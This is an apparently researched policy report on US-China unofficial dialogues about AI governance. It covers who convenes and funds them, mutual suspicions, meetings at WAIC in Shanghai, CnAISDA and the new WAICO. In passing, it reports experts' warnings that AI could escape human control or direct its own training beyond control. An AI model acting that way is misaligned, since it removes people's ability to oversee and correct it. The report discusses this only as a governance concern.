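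Someone involved told the Financial Times that there was no way to set international standards on AI safety without an agreement "between this group of actors". But ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. Any standard the group agreed on would have come from North American companies that build frontier models and Chinese experts who mostly do not, yet Chinese companies would have had to follow it.

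The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Geneva organisation that mostly mediates in armed conflicts, spent two years consulting Chinese, American and other experts about military AI and produced a draft code of conduct. According to HD, the participants were academics and former officials, some with backgrounds in intelligence or weapons design. HD wanted to look past governments' public positions and find limits that the most advanced countries could accept before AI weapons became common.

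HD later held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts with Xiao's centre, CISS. In one scenario, a military AI system misidentifies a civilian ship, and the countries involved have no agreed way to discuss it. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) does not say who paid for the series. European governments, including Norway's and Switzerland's, have long funded HD.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, also in Geneva, works mainly with the UN. During the Global Dialogue in July 2026, it held a side event with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. According to Xinhua, the Tsinghua institute's dean, Xue Lan, said there that openness and cooperation are inherent in scientific progress and indispensable for dealing with global challenges. A listener could take this as criticism of American technology controls, though Xinhua's report does not mention any.

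The Safe AI Forum's funding is the easiest to trace. Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the forum for AI policy work. The Packard Foundation gave it $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the scientists' dialogues. The forum takes no money from companies that develop AI.

Concordia AI is an intermediary based in Beijing. Its founder, Brian Tse, said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, that it sits on Chinese standards committees, advises government bodies and AI companies, and convenes forums at conferences in China and Singapore. Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also wrote a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Kwan Yee Ng, who handles Concordia's work on the UN, the AI summits and Track 2, was previously a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity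 Institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

Tse has consulted for OpenAI and is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). These ties make him useful to foreigners who want to understand Chinese policy and to Chinese institutions that want to understand foreign researchers, but they could also lead both groups to distrust him. Heide was also at GovAI before co-founding the Safe AI Forum, and Open Philanthropy has given GovAI $2.5 million, an overlap that a Chinese official could easily notice.

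### What Chinese officials and scholars have written

When the Financial Times asked about the Shaikh Group's meetings, the Chinese embassy in London replied that China supported "efforts to discuss AI governance" and to develop standards "based on broad consensus". It did not object to a private foreign group gathering Chinese state experts in secret. Objecting would have been awkward, since officials in Beijing had known about the meetings beforehand.

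CISS is openly proud of its foreign partners. In its summary of the European dialogues, it lists its work with HD and Brookings alongside research it does for the Chinese ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance. The summary recommends more meetings, with observers from defence and foreign policy institutions. CISS depends on ministries for commissions, so it probably wouldn't advertise these partnerships if the ministries disapproved of them.

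Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, take part in a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Chinese experts also speak at conferences that Western nonprofits run. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. A month earlier in Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. Both examples come from Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

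Working with foreigners does not seem to have hurt the best-known Chinese participants. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how Fu, Andrew Yao and Xue took part in the international debate on frontier AI and then gained prominent roles in a new Chinese AI safety body. But they were already eminent when they started, and a young researcher without a reputation might find a foreign foundation's invitation riskier.

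Chinese critics of AI safety usually aim at the American government or American companies. Kimmel reports that an op-ed in Chinese state media accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The September Global Times commentary on containment attacked Dario Amodei of Anthropic. China has also punished American nonprofits, but over politics. In December 2019 it announced sanctions on five, including Human Rights Watch and the National Endowment for Democracy, over the Hong Kong protests.

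There is good evidence that Beijing is wary of foreign NGOs in general, but much less evidence that Chinese participants distrust the nonprofits that convene AI dialogues. There is even less direct evidence about their views of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many effective altruists consider AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. Open Philanthropy grew out of this movement, and the Simon Institute's founders came from it too. It is unclear whether Chinese participants know or care about these ties.

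The published record is probably more favourable to the conveners than private opinion is. The scholars who write about these dialogues chose to take part in them, and they have a reason not to insult their partners. People who distrusted the convener would tend not to attend or write about the dialogues.

### Why a participant might distrust the funder

A Chinese participant could find stronger reasons to distrust Open Philanthropy than its being American. In 2019 it provided the founding grant for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers later recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China. One of its co-founders joined Anthropic in 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive wants to keep the restrictions on chip exports to China.

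None of this shows that the Safe AI Forum's dialogues serve containment. A funder can believe that China should not have the best chips and also that scientists from the two countries should talk about dangerous models, perhaps to limit the dangers of a race it expects anyway. But the Global Times read the same two positions in Amodei's essay as a single plan, and a suspicious reader could read a funder's list of grants the same way.

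Chinese participants could also be suspicious of the dialogues' proposals. Kimmel mentions "Plan A", an American scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks China might see such a deal as a covert way to contain it. A well-meaning nonprofit that put the plan on its agenda could meet the same suspicion.

Tse has the opposite impression. The podcast's host, summarising what Tse had told him, said that there was less fear of the United States in Chinese AI circles than of China in the American debate. Tse talks to both groups regularly, but his organisation depends on their willingness to work together, so he has an incentive to be optimistic.

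### Suspicion from the American side

Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, described the Shaikh Group's meetings as covert and called Tsinghua "CCP-backed". The description of Tsinghua is broadly true, since it is a state university. The meetings were kept secret from the public, but the White House knew about them.

A more technical worry is that American participants will give away useful information. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, discusses how to talk about AI risks without leaking sensitive information. An engineer who explains how a company tests its model for dangerous abilities may also reveal what the model can do or how the company trained it. In their report for IAPS, Guest and colleagues suggest focusing on conceptual questions and setting rules against sharing technical details.

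Those rules might reassure the US government, but they make the meeting less useful to Chinese engineers. If a delegation hears a lot about the dangers of powerful models and nothing about how to make them safer, it could well conclude that the Americans only wanted to discourage it.

According to Kimmel, American hawks object more broadly that China has little reason to concede anything in talks and may use them to look responsible while it delays binding rules. Their objection is mostly to official negotiations, but it could also apply to foundation-funded dialogues. Ryan Hass told Brookings that he had heard scepticism about Track 2 both while in government and since leaving.

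Funding raises suspicion in the United States too. The Human Rights Foundation has criticised American public funding of research that involved a Chinese state-backed AI institute. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, says foreign money and state media have helped campaigns against data centres in the United States. Neither complaint concerns a dialogue convener. As in China, there is more evidence of general suspicion than of attacks on conveners. Even so, Guest and colleagues warn that officials might see participants as trying to influence foreign policy without authorisation, and that simply meeting the other side could damage a participant's career.

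### Mixed funding, disclosure and a Chinese co-host

Conveners can try to reduce suspicion by taking money from several sources, but this only helps if the funders are independent of one another and none can stop the dialogue alone. Open Philanthropy provided about 72% of the $1.62 million in the Safe AI Forum's four known grants, though those grants cover different work and probably are not the forum's whole budget. Adding a second American foundation does little to reassure someone worried about American money.

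Chinese funding would make more of a difference. Most simply, each side could pay its own travel costs and the two could split the rest. But a Chinese funder large enough to do this would probably have ties to the state that American critics would notice.

Disclosing grants is easier. It lets participants check the convener's claims and makes the convener look more honest than one that hides its funding. It may not make the funder look better, because anyone who learns that Open Philanthropy pays for the dialogues can also learn that it paid for the research centre at Georgetown. Still, a Chinese participant who discovered the connection independently would probably think worse of a convener that had kept quiet about it.

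A Chinese co-host can change the agenda as well as explain it to officials. In October 2025 an American nonprofit and the China-U.S. Green Fund jointly convened the digital economy dialogue in Beijing. The participants discussed semiconductors and published an agreement, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). In Geneva, American officials had refused to negotiate over chip controls, so an unofficial dialogue with a Chinese co-host gave Chinese participants somewhere to raise the subject.

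Good access to Chinese ministries makes a co-host valuable and can reassure Beijing, but it can also alarm Washington. It gives American critics a reason to say that the dialogue serves the Chinese state. Conveners probably cannot remove Chinese and American suspicions at once. They may do better to choose partners who are useful to both governments and be open about who those partners are.

### What the conveners and their venues changed

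As an outside mediator, the Shaikh Group probably made its two meetings possible, because three competing companies would have found it awkward to invite Chinese state experts themselves. Meeting in Geneva may have helped, since no one had to file the event with the Chinese police, but Singapore might have worked equally well. HD held part of its consultation online.

Attendance is a better basis for comparison. Baidu had stayed away from the Shaikh Group's meetings in neutral Geneva, but it took part in another AI dialogue with Americans, in which the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a body close to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, leads the Chinese side. A Baidu senior vice president and a former Chinese ambassador to Washington attended the dialogue's third meeting, on 28 February 2025, according to CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held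 Successfully* (2025). Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the American side.

A Chinese company may well feel safer accepting an invitation from an organisation with official backing. Tse says that technology companies and policymakers are closely linked in Chinese cities, which would make an official invitation matter more. But the 2023 talks and the 2025 meeting are only loosely comparable, because the 2025 meeting took place by video and was much easier to attend, and Baidu may have had other reasons for missing the 2023 talks.

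The Shaikh Group's meetings produced no known public text of what participants agreed on. HD's consultation produced a draft code, but neither government is known to have adopted it. HD chose experts who could speak without defending their governments' positions, so their agreement is weak evidence of what those governments would accept.

No public evidence shows that any of these conveners changed Chinese participants' views of American motives. Chinese experts attended the second Shaikh Group meeting in October 2023 even though the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls that month. They may have trusted the convener, or they may have distrusted Washington but thought the American companies were worth meeting.

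## Meeting in Beijing and Shanghai

A convener who brings Chinese participants to Geneva or Singapore usually has to help them get permission to travel and explain to their employers who is paying. Holding the meeting in China avoids most of this and lets foreigners meet people who rarely leave the country. But it gives the Chinese government much more control over the meeting, and some Americans will not come.

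### Access to officials and companies

In July 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton went to Shanghai, apparently on his first visit to China. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, warns that AI could escape human control. He met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary and a member of the 24-man Politburo, and later met a vice minister of science and technology, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also met Chen, although he had helped shape the Biden administration's chip restrictions, according to OODA Loop. A Politburo member seems unlikely to fly to Venice to meet the IDAIS scientists.

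Company leaders can be hard to meet abroad too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Cost matters more for junior staff. A Shanghai laboratory can send ten young engineers to a meeting across the city for less than the price of one flight to Switzerland, and none of them needs approval for a foreign trip.

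A Chinese co-host also makes it harder to dismiss the agenda as foreign. That same week in Shanghai, six organisations held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Three were based in Beijing (Concordia AI and two Tsinghua institutes), and the others were the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups.

### What visitors give up

The host usually decides who may attend and what the public hears. On 12 November 2026, members of American political parties, strategists and business people met Chinese officials in Beijing. According to News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Liu Haixing of the Chinese Communist Party's International Department called for a "stable, sound and sustainable" relationship, and the Americans urged its "long-term, stable and sound development". The Americans may well have said something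 similar, but the reported wording sounds like their host's.

Hinton's public speeches in Shanghai were largely about dangers such as loss of control, but the official readouts of his private meetings do not specify which dangers he raised. Xinhua quoted Schmidt on the "tremendous progress" of Chinese models. A visitor who comes to warn may therefore appear in the Chinese press mainly as an admirer.

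Some visitors also worry about exit bans, which China sometimes uses to stop people from leaving the country, often without notice. In July 2025, days before Hinton's visit, news broke that China was not allowing a US Commerce Department employee who had come to see family to leave. Wells Fargo suspended staff travel to China that month because one of its bankers could not leave either. The State Department still mentioned exit bans when it softened its travel advice in November 2024.

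Surveillance is a related concern. A 2023 revision of China's counter-espionage law extended it to documents and data that bear on "national security and interests", which is broad enough to make a foreign engineer hesitate to take notes on a Chinese computing cluster. Rules from 2024 also set out how state security officers may inspect phones and laptops. There is no public report of anyone having trouble leaving China after an AI safety meeting, so the risk to a famous scientist is probably small. It may be larger for a Chinese American researcher with relatives in China, or for someone who works on chip controls.

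AI laboratories have their own reasons to keep employees away from meetings in China, since any intelligence service would be interested in a laptop with details of an unreleased model. American officials travel to China, but usually to meet their counterparts. If they attended a large Chinese conference on AI governance, they would be in the audience for a policy that Washington opposes.

### The World AI Conference

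Several national ministries and the Shanghai government founded the World AI Conference (WAIC) in 2018, according to Sixth Tone. Much of it is a trade fair. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described humanoid robots and sweating crowds in one building, and officials and academics speaking in another across the street. China has used the diplomatic part of the conference to present its own ideas for governing AI. Most of the 2025 details below come from Concordia AI, and the 2026 attendance figures come from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

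| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening speaker | Premier Li Qiang | Xi Jinping |
| Governments and international bodies at the high-level meeting | More than 30 | About 80 |
| Forums | More than 100 | Nearly 160 |
| Main document | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Chair's Statement |
| New AI organisation | China proposed it | 29 countries signed its founding agreement |
| Visitors from the United States | Eric Schmidt, Craig Mundie and Stuart Russell, among others | Think-tank researchers and the head of the New York Academy of Sciences, among others |

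The 2025 plan contained 13 proposals, including shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise and a global framework for sharing information about threats. These are close to the subjects that Bessent listed before the Shenzhen meeting. But the conference, not the central government, had issued the Chinese plan, and the plan named no body to carry it out. That week Trump had also published a rival AI plan, which The Japan Times (2025) described as "a sort of call to arms".

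Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 in 2024. For the first time, one of the main sessions was explicitly about safety. At that session, Yu Xiaohui, head of the state research institute CAICT, warned that people could use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In another main session, the scientist Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. Because both men advise the state, their warnings may carry more weight in Beijing than a visitor's would.

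Xi attended for the first time in 2026 and gave the keynote address. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote for DigiChina that the speech contained his first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk of AI in particular. She was not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. In the same part of the speech he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Chinese delegates had made a similar complaint in Geneva.

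Four of the 15 points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* deal mainly with safety. They call for leading companies to develop frontier models "with prudence" and for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. Many of the smaller sessions were also about agents. Speakers discussed, for example, whether an agent should have legal status and whether a humanoid robot needs an identity card. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Sixth Tone that experts were more worried than before about attacks on critical infrastructure. A governance forum run by Tsinghua University drew over 300 people, including some from governments and UN agencies, according to *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), from the university's I-AIIG.

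Two Americans who attended came away with different impressions of how seriously China takes safety, which they described in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution" since the previous year and quoted a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Alvin Graylin found that companies treated safety as a matter of obeying rules, and that regulators still cared most about politically sensitive content. They may both be right, since Triolo wrote mostly about safety institutes, while Graylin relied on people at companies and people close to the regulators.

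Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, noted that none of the prominent Western technologists and former officials from earlier years, such as Schmidt and Hinton, were present. The American companies Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon had exhibited in 2025, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and China Clash Over AI Governance at Shanghai Conference*. The main accounts of the two conferences name no serving American official, though a consulate may have sent somebody. It is unclear why the prominent guests stayed away in 2026, when Trump and Xi were on better terms than a year earlier.

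### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes such as Britain's, which need a Chinese body to deal with. It is a coalition of existing institutions, in which Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan have prominent roles.

The association's official standing was uncertain until the 2025 conference, where it ran the session on safety. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the state planning commission, said there that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support. Updated voluntary safety commitments, signed by 22 Chinese companies, were also released at the session. One new commitment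 was to take part in international dialogues on AI safety.

Government support does not necessarily bring authority over companies. If the British institute wanted to know whether an unreleased Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen, CnAISDA could probably find the right experts and arrange a meeting, but there is no public sign that it could make a company hand over the model. Triolo says much the same of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which may have the best technical team in China for such a test. The American and British institutes have also relied largely on companies' consent.

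Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because China divides the work among laboratories, universities and standards bodies. If so, a foreign institute that deals only with CnAISDA may miss the people who run the tests. Most of the organisations he names are in Beijing or Shanghai, which is another reason to meet there.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

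At the 2025 conference, Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create it. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The conference's closing statement puts more emphasis on helping developing countries catch up.

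The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). No G7 or EU country signed (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*). Membership had reportedly grown to 38 by mid-August (ChinaTechNews, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026, citing the South China Morning Post).

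WAICO is outside the UN system, although its founding agreement invokes the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Graylin thinks China does intend to compete with other institutions, but that the planned training and computing programmes overlap with what the UN wants to do anyway. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that Beijing's earlier attempts at such organisations had not been very successful, and that she wanted to see a broader membership before taking this one seriously.

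In response, the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June, warning that membership of the American-led Pax Silica could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives", according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, which relays a Reuters report. The Straits Times had put the number of countries at about a dozen. The draft did not name China, and it is unclear whether Washington ever sent it.

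The letter may be aimed at a small problem, since Kazakhstan was then the only country known to belong to both groups. A newsletter, AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, argues that a country could join both without contradiction, because Pax Silica deals with minerals, energy and chips while WAICO deals with standards and training. But an American official told Reuters, "you can't have it both ways," so Washington may care less about the overlap than about the loyalty that membership implies.

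### From guest to host

China decides who speaks at WAIC in Shanghai and what the closing statement contains, whereas Britain admitted it to only part of the Bletchley summit. Because China can attract 80 delegations to its own meeting, it has less need of a neutral country to make sure it is heard. WAIC therefore gives China a substitute for summits like Bletchley, but it is poorly suited to a private meeting with the United States because an American negotiator would be one guest among hundreds.

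China's move from guest to host also gives Americans more reason to be suspicious. An American official might see the 2025 proposal for shared testing platforms as a way for China to learn how American companies evaluate their models. Some of the demand for neutral venues may now come from Americans who are unwilling to meet in Shanghai.

The two groups could make neutral hosts harder to find. Washington's draft letter treats membership of WAICO, the Chinese organisation, as taking a side. If Singapore accepted its invitation to join, Washington might trust it less as a host, and if it refused under American pressure, Beijing might trust it less. Kazakhstan has joined both groups, but this seems to have worried Washington rather than made the country look neutral.

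Tsinghua University's CISS asked in a podcast whether the United States and China might engage with each other through WAICO. They could, since the organisation is open to all countries, but an American administration that objects to AI governance at the UN is unlikely to prefer an organisation based in Shanghai.

### Choosing a place for each purpose

Chinese officials are easier to reach in China than at a neutral venue. A scientist who wants a minister in Beijing to hear a warning should go there, just as a Chinese scientist who wants to reach the White House should go to Washington. Even at the best neutral venues, scientists can usually meet only people who will report back to those officials.

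Whether Beijing or Shanghai suits frank technical talk depends on who has to attend. Chinese engineers told Graylin in Shanghai that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that companies still trained their best models largely on American-designed hardware abroad. Four months later, the US Commerce Department restricted that kind of remote access. There is no sign that its rule drew on Graylin's conversations, and others had already reported the practice, but an engineer who had spoken so freely might well regret it. Meeting in a neutral city would not have removed that risk, since Graylin could have published the same remarks if he had heard them in Singapore.

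If staff from American labs must also attend, a third country is probably better. The Americans can bring their laptops with somewhat less worry, and a Huawei researcher can attend without an American visa.

Official negotiators have less need of the special access China offers or of a neutral city, because they can meet whichever colleagues their governments choose and they have diplomatic protection. When relations are tolerable, taking turns hosting is fair enough, and the two governments did this in Beijing and New York in 2026. A neutral city becomes useful when neither side is willing to visit the other, as in the tariff dispute of early 2025.

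### What meeting in China has changed

WAIC exists to bring people to Shanghai, so it could hardly have taken place in Geneva. The smaller meetings around it could have, but they may have happened only because so many experts were already in Shanghai for the conference. WAIC thus gave experts an occasion to meet, as a neutral venue is meant to do, even though Shanghai was not neutral.

The venue's clearest effect was on attendance, which it both helped and hurt. Hinton met a Politburo member because he was in Shanghai, but no serving American official is known to have come. Fewer famous Americans attended in 2026 than in 2025, but the city cannot be the reason, since it was the same in both years. The drop might be due to the change of speaker from Li to Xi, or to guests' own judgments about publicity.

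The two governments agreed on nothing at either conference. The plan and the Chair's Statement were the host's own documents, and the United States did not have to accept or refuse them.

Graylin's conversations are the best available evidence of what Chinese participants believed, because they took place privately in China, where nobody could blame a foreign host for the participants' suspicion. The people he spoke to were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, since laboratories short of it are more likely to skip tests. The most frequent request was that the United States remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists.

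These were partly bargaining positions, and Graylin, who favours a trial removal of some companies from the lists, may have given them more weight than another visitor would. But they are very close to what Yang Tao's delegation said in Geneva in 2024. The Chinese raised the chip controls even in Shanghai, where they were meeting in their own country, with a Chinese convener and an agenda written by their own government.
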